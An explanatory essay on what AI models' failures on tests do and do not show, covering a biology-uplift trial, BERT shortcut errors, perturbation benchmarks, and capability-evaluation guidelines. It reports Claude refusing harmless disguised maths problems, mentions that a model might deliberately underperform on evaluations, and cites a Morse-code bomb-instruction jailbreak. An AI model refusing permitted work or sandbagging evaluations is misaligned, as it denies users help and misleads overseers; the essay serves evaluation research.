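People make the same mistake with null results in experiments on people, because "we found no significant difference" sounds like "there is no difference". This became important for AI safety in 2026. Models score very well on written biology tests, and researchers worry that the models could help an untrained person make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a physical experiment to test this concern in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

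In one trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. The tasks stood in for the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not language models. The others could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

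The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This result doesn't prove that the models of 2025 were no help to a novice in a laboratory, or a slight hindrance, though someone could easily report it that way.

The trial had nine successes in total, too few to support either conclusion. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the rate without language models is 6.6%, the rate with them could plausibly be anything from about 1.6% to about 17%.

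Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks were far harder than their advisers expected, which left the trial with too small a chance of detecting a real effect. They calculate that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if the models had doubled a participant's odds of success, and a 73% chance if the models had tripled them.

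Bayes' rule applies to these figures as it does to a model's failures. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the models doubled the odds and that they had no effect. A non-significant result had a 64% chance if the models doubled the odds and about a 95% chance if they had no effect, so seeing one should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If the choice were instead between a tripling and no effect, again equally likely at first, the probability of a tripling should fall to about 22%. The result is therefore some evidence against a large effect and very little against a moderate one.

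Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that, for a typical task of this type, access to language models multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance. But other measures also favored the group with language models, which did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Its success rate at growing cells was 68.8%, compared with 55.3% for the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance.

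If the interval is about right, the null result rules out the possibility that the models of mid-2025 made these novices three or ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Some people might have predicted an effect that large from the models' written test scores. A larger trial could narrow the range further.

A larger trial of the same design would still not show whether the models or the participants caused the failures. Forty per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which questions to ask or which answers to distrust. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and better questions might not have prevented these errors. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case, in which more skilled users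 work with newer models and better tools.

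## When failure is good evidence that an ability is missing

A count of failures can't distinguish a missing ability from an obstacle that affects every attempt, but the pattern of failures sometimes can. Suppose two pupils take a test of twenty sums, ten of which require carrying a 1, and each gets ten wrong. The first pupil's mistakes are spread across both kinds of sum, while the second pupil missed exactly the ten that require carrying. If her mistakes had been random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 184,756. She almost certainly wasn't carrying, and probably doesn't know how, while the first pupil may only have been careless.

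Failure is the strongest evidence that an ability is missing when the ability is general by definition. Knowing how to add, for example, means having a method that works for any two numbers. The method doesn't depend on whether the question says "plus" or "and", or whether the numbers count apples or debts, so someone using it shouldn't fail on an easy sum because the wording changed. If a model does fail for that reason, it may have produced even its correct answers some other way, so the failure also weakens the evidence from its successes.

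Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, calls a behaviour robust if minor changes in conditions would not affect it, including changes that never happen. He points out that failure can be robust too. Someone who always holds her map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost wherever she goes. A consistent error like hers suggests a definite but wrong method.

A model that fails when a question is reworded may still contain a general method for answering it, because a shortcut can override that method. In small networks that had learned modular addition, for example, memorised answers overrode the general method.

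### Errors that a shortcut predicts

The clearest example comes from 2019, when language models were much smaller. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The banker saw the actor" follows from "The banker near the judge saw the actor", but "The lawyer called the judge" doesn't follow from "The judge called the lawyer". One model was BERT, which Google had released the year before. McCoy and colleagues trained it for this task on MNLI, a collection of almost 400,000 sentence pairs, and it got about 84% of MNLI's test questions right.

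They suspected that BERT was answering "follows" whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. Training would have reinforced this shortcut, because it gave the right answer for 2,158 of the training pairs and the wrong answer for only 261. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could have learned to treat negation as an exception and kept the shortcut for everything else.

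To find out, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the first. The second sentence followed from the first in only half of the pairs. A model using the shortcut would say that it followed in all of them, and BERT came close to doing so. BERT was almost always right when the second sentence did follow. When the subject and object had changed places, as with the judge and the lawyer, it was right 0% of the time, although guessing would have given 50%. It did better on a few other types, but still scored far below chance across all the pairs where the second sentence didn't follow.

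The total score would not have shown this. A model that always answers "follows" gets 50% of the 30,000 pairs right, and so does a model that guesses. But the guessing model's mistakes are spread over both halves, while the other model's are all in one.

Several common explanations for failure don't apply here. BERT received two sentences and returned a label, so unclear instructions can't explain its errors. The test wasn't impossibly hard either. McCoy and colleagues gave part of it to people, and three linguists averaged 97%, while 95 people recruited online averaged 76%. The online group found these pairs harder than ordinary MNLI pairs, but they were right about equally often when the second sentence followed from the first (75%) and when it didn't (77%), so the shortcut probably didn't cause their mistakes.

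BERT lacked something narrower than an understanding of grammar. Another researcher had found that it was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it could probably tell a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues think the training pairs had not made clear how to use that information to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they added 30,000 pairs like the new ones to the training data, BERT did very well on the test. But it didn't always generalise. In one experiment, they left valid inferences from passive sentences out of the added pairs but kept invalid ones, and BERT got 0% of the valid ones right, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut. So the original trained model lacked the ability, but this type of network could learn at least part of it.

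### Changes that shouldn't matter

Testers can also look for shortcuts without guessing in advance what they are, by changing something that should make no difference and checking whether the model still succeeds. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the American mathematics examination, in 13 ways. One disguise reversed the order of the words. Another wove two problems together word by word, and a third wrote the text into a grid, down the first column and up the second. The mathematics stayed the same, and the prompt explained any disguise that needed explaining. Golikov and colleagues tested eight models, with 8 attempts per problem for the commercial ones and 16 for those with public weights.

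| Model | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Most of the fall in Claude's performance came from refusals, although it looks like a collapse of reasoning. Golikov and colleagues suspect that Claude's safety filters misclassified the disguised text as an attempt to trick the model. Claude doesn't attempt a problem when it refuses, so a refusal is almost no evidence of whether it could have solved the problem.

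Qwen3 fell to 0% on some of the disguises that break words into single characters. Golikov and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of models like this is overfitted to ordinary text. But a model that can't put the characters back together never reaches the mathematics. Asking the models only to decode the text would have shown how many failures came from that step. Gemini's results suggest that decoding can matter a great deal. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text wound back and forth along the rows of a grid, and 65% when it wound up and down the columns. Since the problems were identical, the difference must come from reading the grid or from the effort of reading it. Answers that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens also counted as failures.

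GPT-5.4's performance fell only slightly, which is evidence that it has the ability. If its success had depended on the familiar look of an AIME problem, these disguises should have made it fail. It could still have relied on memory, because the problems are public and a model could decode one and then recall its solution. But critics who count it against a model when its success is fragile should count this result in GPT-5.4's favour.

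Plain rewording is a cleaner test, because it adds no puzzle to decode. *The Wording Effect* (2026) gives the example of a school mathematics problem whose answer is 188 mm. When the sentences were reordered, Phi-4, a fairly small model from Microsoft, replied that it didn't have enough information. The study counts changes in both directions, from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If most changes are from right to wrong, the original phrasing was probably helping the model. If both kinds are about equally common, the model is unstable, but it doesn't depend on that particular phrasing.

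Studies differ somewhat on how fragile recent models are. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) gradually increased seven kinds of change. The stronger models still performed well under surface changes that preserved the meaning, and the point at which a model's performance collapsed depended on the kind of change. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and altered spacing lowered the scores of even the largest models it tested by several percentage points, and that Claude Opus 4.5's score fell about as much as those of models with public weights.

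A model can lose several points and still have the ability. If typos make it misread 5% of the questions and do nothing else, its accuracy can fall by at most five points. Larger drops need more explanation. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 100 school mathematics problems. Letting it write out its reasoning raised its score from 42% to 90%, but typos lowered that to 70%. Misreading could explain this drop only if the model misread at least a fifth of the problems. We would need to know how well people do with the same typos to judge whether the drop is unusually bad.

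### Sorting failures by what they share

A low score can also come from a fault in how the model writes its answers, and examining the answers marked wrong may reveal this. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe two such investigations at Baidu, a Chinese technology company. In one, further training had cut a model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by almost half, to 25.14. Li and colleagues examined the model's output and found that it often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because a fault in the training process had stopped it from learning when to end its text. They corrected the fault without changing the training data, and the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the further training.

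In the other investigation, a model solved none of the 2026 AIME problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Its failures on mathematics were concentrated in problems that combined certain operations, such as keeping track of constraints, checking boundary cases and counting. After Li and colleagues trained it on examples chosen to match those combinations, it solved 26.67% of the AIME problems at least once in 128 attempts.

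Some of that improvement may be luck, because random guessing among the thousand possible answers would solve about 12% of the problems in 128 tries. The original score of zero is more informative given that figure, because a model that does worse than guessing is probably repeating the same wrong answers or failing to answer in the required format. Testers should check which, since a formatting problem had already misled them once.

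### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Inconsistent answers can be evidence that a model lacks an ability. A person who can explain what an ABAB rhyme scheme is can normally tell which lines have to rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

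They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haiku for the same reason, so one or two questions will expose her mistake. To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible use of the concept as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions that separates people who have the concept from people who don't. For any human interpretation f,

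if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation of the concept differs from f\*. An exam written for people can't detect this, because it only works if anyone who misunderstands the concept that badly gets at least some questions wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write its own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misclassified about 27% of the examples, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 equals the 50% error rate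 expected by chance.

These are high rates for concepts that the models had just defined. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did no better overall than the others, so a lack of room to reason doesn't seem to be the main cause. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter exam, counting only cases in which a model had defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. The model's later answers in those cases were only modestly better.

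The study is less convincing about people. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, and they print examples, some of which are persuasive. But a selection of striking errors can't replace a control group like the one McCoy and colleagues used. Many people who can define dominance find it hard to write a strategic game with a given number of players and a dominant strategy for only one of them. The post also objects that doubling the error rates inflates them. It halves all three columns to correct this, but only the classification figures had been doubled, so its rates for writing and editing are too low. Even so, its author doubts that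 people who could define the concepts would fail as often as 20 to 30% of the time.

A second experiment in the same study has a different weakness. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write questions, answer them and grade their own answers, and counted a disagreement as a failure to understand. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but didn't accept that answer when grading it. Claude was inconsistent, but its mistake was in the grading. A model that can work out a relationship but can't reliably check its own work has a narrower problem than not understanding what cousins are.

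The study shows that a correct definition from these models, most of which date from 2024, was poor evidence that they could use the concept. It is weaker evidence that they lacked the concept. A model that receives tokens instead of letters or sounds may know what a rhyme is and still have trouble producing one, which may explain some of the literary failures but not the failures in game theory.

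### The level at which a model starts to fail

Most abilities, including reasoning, come in degrees. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measure them with a method called ADeLe, which rates each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the amount of work involved. A rating of 0 means the question makes no demand of that kind, and the top rating is 5 or above. They used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings of a sample correlated well with ratings that five people had agreed on (0.86 on average).

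To find a model's ability on one scale, they select the questions on which that demand is the largest and plot the model's success rate at each level. They then fit an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (a − d))),

where d is the level of demand, k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, ability in natural science came out at 4.3.

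We can use the curve to work out how surprising a failure is. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 1.5. A model with an ability of 4.3 would then fail about 74% of questions at level 5 but only about 3% at level 2. We would expect a model with this ability to fail a level 5 question. But if it fails ten different level 2 questions in a row, something is wrong that the scale doesn't describe, and a tester should look for a bad prompt or a faulty question before concluding anything about the model's knowledge of science.

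ADeLe can also identify which of a model's abilities is too low for a task. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The method predicts failure because the second demand exceeds the second ability. The prediction comes before the test, so the result can prove it wrong.

An average score is less useful for this because it depends on the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of the selected science questions right. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower Llama's average to below 40%, while its estimated ability would stay at 4.3. Rating the amount of work on a separate scale also keeps a question made up of ten simple additions from counting as harder arithmetic.

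The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), it found that models can reason "but only to a point", and that studies with opposite conclusions had tested different levels of difficulty. That probably explains part of the disagreement over Apple's puzzles, too. Researchers still need to look at error patterns, because the scales describe difficulty in terms people can understand, and a model may have a gap that doesn't follow them. For example, BERT failed on "The judge called the lawyer", a sentence that would rate as very easy.

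### An ability that no failure could disprove

Critics of language models fairly object that if a defender can blame the prompt, then the tokenizer, then the token budget, and then some obstacle that nobody has found, no failure can count against the claim that the model has the ability. Harding and Sharadin's definition seems to allow these excuses, because no finite list of failures can refute the claim that a model would succeed under some set of conditions.

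Nobody can refute a claim that something exists somewhere in the universe, such as a white raven, but we can check whether there is one in a particular cage. Limiting the search likewise makes a claim about a model's abilities checkable. Before the test, both sides agree on which conditions to try, how much time and money to spend, and what result will count as absence.

Suppose two people disagree about whether a model can translate legal contracts from Finnish. They might agree to spend two weeks and $5,000 trying six prompts, with and without a chain of thought, at two token budgets, and then to test the best combination on 200 new contracts. If lawyers accept fewer than 10 of the translations, the person who said the model could do it concedes. They would then conclude that the model can't do the task with that much effort. This is a weaker claim than "it can't", but much more useful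 than "it failed when I tried", because other people can see how hard someone has already looked.

Fixing the terms in advance also keeps a critic from responding to each success by making the questions harder, just as it keeps a defender from responding to each failure by changing the prompt. The standard for success has to be clear enough for someone else to apply. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) makes this point about tests for dangerous abilities. If the threshold is "high-school level", at least an expert should be able to tell what counts as reaching it.

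After losing such a test, a defender could still claim, perhaps correctly, that a seventh prompt would have worked. That is a new prediction, and the defender should be responsible for checking it.

### Searching for dangerous abilities

How hard to search depends on what happens if the conclusion is wrong. Let p be the probability that a model still has an ability after a series of failures. If a false "cannot" costs M and a false "can" costs F, then acting on "cannot" has the lower expected cost only when p × M is less than (1 − p) × F, which means

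p < F / (F + M).

Let p be the probability that the model has the ability. If wrongly saying "cannot" is as bad as wrongly saying "can", we can conclude "cannot" when p is below 50%. If a false "cannot" is 99 times worse, p has to be below 1%. In the invented example, 30 failures in three set-ups reduced p from 50% to 6%. That is low enough for an accountant to decide against buying a product, but too high to declare that a model can't help someone break into a power station's computers.

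Developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could do something dangerous. METR (2024) published guidelines for elicitation in these tests, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. METR wants the score to reflect what the model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement. Otherwise, a thief who stole the weights could train the model a little more, or one of millions of users could find a better prompt, and the model would turn out to be more capable than its score indicated. A developer could also adjust a model so that it failed the test's tasks but kept most of the underlying ability.

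METR's testers use one set of tasks to improve the prompts, tools and training, and keep a second set for the final measurement. They sort the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the tester does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fixes it and runs the task again, or counts the run as a success |
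| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the practice tasks, then counts what remains as failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fixes it on the practice tasks if possible, or treats it as spurious |

Under the guidelines, testers can stop fixing failures once they meet two conditions. They must have dealt with all the spurious failures on the practice tasks. They must also have addressed either every major type of failure or the five most important ones, with new types appearing once those are fixed. They then run the final tasks and don't fix the failures that remain. This is a workable answer to the complaint about endless excuses, because it defines which excuses the testers will accept and when they will stop looking for more.

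METR lists repeated mistakes in the same direction as one sign that a bad habit is spurious, as when a model always assumes that the task must be easier than it is. BERT's mistakes also all went in one direction, yet they were good evidence that it lacked an ability. A consistent error shows that there is probably a single cause. Whether that cause is a superficial habit or a missing method depends on what it takes to remove it. METR counts a failure as spurious if a small fix works for practically all tasks. BERT needed 30,000 new examples, and even a large set of them didn't always carry over to types of sentence it hadn't seen.

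Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests checking this later by asking another team to try to beat the result. If that team succeeds easily, the first team was wrong to conclude that the model lacked the ability. METR also lists warning signs of poor elicitation, such as a low success rate on easy tasks. Excluding or repeating runs should never lower the model's score.

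METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. It admits that the process may still underestimate a model if some easily fixed weakness doesn't show up as a recognisable failure. The process may also overestimate a model if testers excuse real failures. When METR published the guidelines, it hadn't yet run a full evaluation with them, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

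*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends similar safeguards. It sets out how a developer might argue that a model is safe because it can't carry out a serious cyberattack. It recommends that the developer document the elicitation, have independent reviewers read the report and the transcripts of individual runs, and set conservative thresholds. If the real danger begins with attacks that take an expert a month, for instance, a developer might set the threshold at attacks that take a week, so that moderately underestimating the model's ability doesn't lead to disaster.

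A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case its failures would be weaker evidence still.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests aren't sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. In one of its examples, researchers discovered only after a system's release that it consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. The safety tests had presumably included questions about bombs, but not in Morse code. Although no one can guarantee in advance that an ability is missing, a negative result deserves far more trust if it has survived a month of skilled effort and a second team's attempt to overturn it than if it is based on an afternoon of prompting.

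### When the cause doesn't matter

Someone who wants to rely on a model has the opposite worry, because the more harmful mistake for them is to conclude wrongly that it can do a task. Like Nora's client, a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records mainly needs to know how often the model will fail, for example by omitting an allergy, when given the hospital's own prompt and its doctors' typing mistakes. The tester therefore has no reason to excuse any failure that will also occur in use.

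The same result can therefore count as either a spurious failure or a real one. When Claude refused to read disguised mathematics problems, the refusals would have been spurious under METR's guidelines, because a little further training could probably remove them. A customer who needed those problems solved would also have been right to count them as failures. The hospital should also ignore what the model could do with a better prompt unless it intends to use that prompt.

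The pattern of errors still matters to these users, because it determines which precautions work. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules with chains of exceptions, in which a person who fails the ordinary requirement may qualify through an exemption. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly judged a 59-year-old veteran ineligible in all three runs, and it made the same mistake in every run of most other cases about exemptions for veterans. Three runs of one question are weak evidence that Claude couldn't apply such rules under any prompt. But they show that a benefits office wouldn't have helped this applicant by asking three times and taking the majority answer, though it would have by having a person check every refusal.

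Users also have to repeat their tests. GPT-5.4 got all of the study's questions about spacecraft right but scored 96.6% on a set about construction insurance in March 2026. When the researchers retested it later, it no longer made those errors.

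## Claims that language models cannot do something

People made sweeping claims about what machines can't do long before language models existed. Turing discussed some of them in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". People who make these claims grant that machines can do many things but insist that nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

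People usually gave no support for the claim that machines cannot do something. Turing suspected that they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought many limitations of the machines people knew came from their very small storage.

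One supposed disability was that machines can't make mistakes. Turing replied that a machine in perfect working order can still reach a false conclusion. If it learns from examples by induction, we should expect it to be wrong occasionally.

Turing also discussed Ada Lovelace's 1842 claim that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". He agreed that she had no evidence that it could. But the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, the right program could make it imitate any other digital machine, including one that can originate something, if such a machine is possible. Its behavior with the programs people had thought of was therefore poor evidence of what it could do with others.

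Turing's objection doesn't show that any particular negative claim is false. A child in an English village who expects the next stranger to speak English will usually be right, and so will someone who expects next month's model to have the same faults as this month's. Induction becomes risky when the conclusion covers cases very different from those observed. Concluding that all faults will disappear because a few have carries the same risk.

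### One model, one method, every machine

Evidence that one model can't do something comes from testing that model in varied set-ups. A claim about a training method, such as "no model trained only to predict text will ever keep track of objects in a story", needs evidence from several models trained that way, of different sizes and with different amounts of training data. The trend across these models matters more than any single result. If the error rate falls from 60% to 40% to 25% as models grow, that is evidence against the claim even though every model still makes many errors, whereas an error rate that stays near 60% is evidence for the claim.

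A claim about all future machines covers methods nobody has invented yet, so it needs an argument based on something all machines have in common.

A mathematical proof can establish that a method won't work, but only under the assumptions of the proof. A simple artificial neuron is a good example. It receives two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" when

a × x + b × y > t,

where training sets the numbers a, b and t. Suppose we want it to output "yes" when exactly one input is 1. It must output "no" when both are 0, so t can't be negative. It must output "yes" when either input is 1 alone, so a and b must each be greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t. But the neuron must also output "no" when both inputs are 1, which requires a + b to be at most t. No amount of training can satisfy all these conditions.

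Adding a second neuron solves the problem. It computes h, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The first neuron can then output "yes" when x + y − 2h > 0.5. The proof about one neuron is still correct, but it does not establish a limit on networks of neurons. Similarly, Merrill and Sabharwal's results about Transformers apply only to a single pass.

### Trophies, cookies and grape juice

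In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a well-known claim about a method in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. He gave GPT-2 the beginnings of sentences to complete. It gave the total for two trophies plus another as five, and for four plates with one cookie each as 24 cookies. It completed a sentence about someone from Athens by saying they speak Greek, but said someone from Mykonos speaks Creole. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark Marcus created.

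Marcus concluded that GPT-2 was a huge experiment in learning from data with almost no built-in knowledge, and that "so far it has failed". People who retell this tend to leave out "so far". He also concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. He was right that GPT-2 was unreliable, but his evidence about the method was weaker because he had tested only one model. He did also argue that the problems were much the same as those of small networks 25 years earlier.

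GPT-3 came out a few months later. The forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* put Marcus's questions to it as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, and reported that it had handled all of them well so far. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of the failed prompts, word for word, on a newer version of GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he counted between five and seven successes, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried a similar prompt for each one, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples, and found no sign that it had.

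One of the doubtful cases was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which GPT-3 completed with "Spanish". Alexander thought this was sensible, because Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English. When he reworded the prompt as a plain statement about a person's first language, GPT-3 completed it with "English".

By then, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had also tested GPT-3. They published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the subtitle "OpenAI's language generator has no idea what it's talking about" (Marcus and Davis, 2020). In one example, someone drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." Across all 157 tests, they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

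Marcus and Davis call these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult and excluded any that AI Dungeon, a game running on a version of GPT-3, answered reasonably. Without this selection, GPT-3 would presumably have succeeded more than 45% of the time.

Alexander reran six of the published failures on the newer version. He judged four answers right, one partly right and one wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022) responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by rerunning the whole set, this time as 80 tests. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. They objected that Alexander could only have found improvement, because he had retested only failures. Some answers had got worse. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, there are seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

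Their objection is sound. A model with an even chance of success on every prompt would get at least four out of six right about 34% of the time, even if it had not improved. But the rerun doesn't rule out an improvement either. If we treat the tests as independent, the 95% interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Davis and Marcus also noticed that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers and kept to the subject better, differences that a count of successes doesn't measure.

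In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that the question was whether the general phenomena recurred, not whether particular sentences still caused trouble. He predicted that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

Marcus was right that fixing an example needn't fix the underlying problem. Alexander had said so too, pointing out that someone could keep improving ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, without making it intelligent. But Marcus's prediction was too easy to fulfil. If GPT-4 handled 95% of such prompts correctly and the two of them tried 300 in a day, they could expect 15 failures. The prediction would have to include the failure rate to distinguish a poor model from a good one.

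The psychologist Steven Pinker, siding with Marcus in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief. He explained this by GPT-3's lack of any way to represent intentions. People now use language models for both tasks, so whatever kept them from using GPT-3 did not rule out such uses for later models.

### A bet about a fox wearing lipstick

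The same argument arose about image models. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, which means combining parts correctly into a whole. If a prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick might end up on the astronaut. Alexander expected ordinary progress to solve this. A reader called Vitor replied that solving it required an internal model of the world and seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

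Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of their $100 bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would get ten attempts at each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Besides the fox, the prompts described a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder, a man looking at a cat in a top hat, a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball.

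| Date | Model | Prompts passed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, 4 according to a forum post |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Alexander first claimed to have won his bet after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen refused to draw people, so he asked for robots instead. Surge AI, a company whose staff evaluate the output of AI models, had ten people check the pictures. They found that only the cat clearly passed, and they split evenly over the best llama because some weren't sure the globe at its rear was a bell. Alexander withdrew his claim.

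Forecasters in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) were also too optimistic. They put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%, but no model won the bet that year. Alexander later gave Imagen 3 three passes, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four. GPT-4o then drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, and Gwern, the judge both sides had accepted, agreed that Alexander had won.

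The bet was easy for the model to win. A model with only a 10% chance of getting each picture right would get at least one of ten pictures right for a given prompt 65% of the time, and would pass at least three of the five prompts 77% of the time, so barely winning would have shown very little about its ability. Five successes in five first attempts are much better evidence, because a model with a success rate below about 55% would do that less than one time in twenty.

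In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and developers could have trained the model on similar scenes. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. It had also failed a harder prompt from Alexander that combined a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper in one picture.

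These failures refute the claim that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality, but they don't show that it had memorised the bet's prompts. Marcus's scene was new, but it was also much harder, and either difference could explain the failures. Testing GPT-4o on new scenes about as complicated as the old ones would separate the two explanations. Marcus reports that it correctly drew one scene that nearly fits this description, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

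Vitor was wrong about how hard these scenes were, since AI managed them in June 2025 without being human-level. Marcus was right that success with a few scenes doesn't extend to every scene.

### From about 5% to 97.6%

A negative result can become outdated quickly. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. It then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models.

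The second score comes from the corrected set of 43 problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved all 19 of the faulty problems and lost credit because the answer key was wrong, its score would have been only about 43%.

It is still true that the best models in July 2025 failed about 95% of these problems, but a claim at that time that language models can't do mathematics at this level would have been wrong within 14 months. Not every weakness disappears this fast, and mathematics is unusually well suited to training on problems with checkable answers.

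### How a narrow failure becomes a general claim

False claims about what language models can't do are rarely deliberate. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) examines how they arise in research on language. Bowman uses "underclaiming" to mean implying that the best systems are much less capable than they are.

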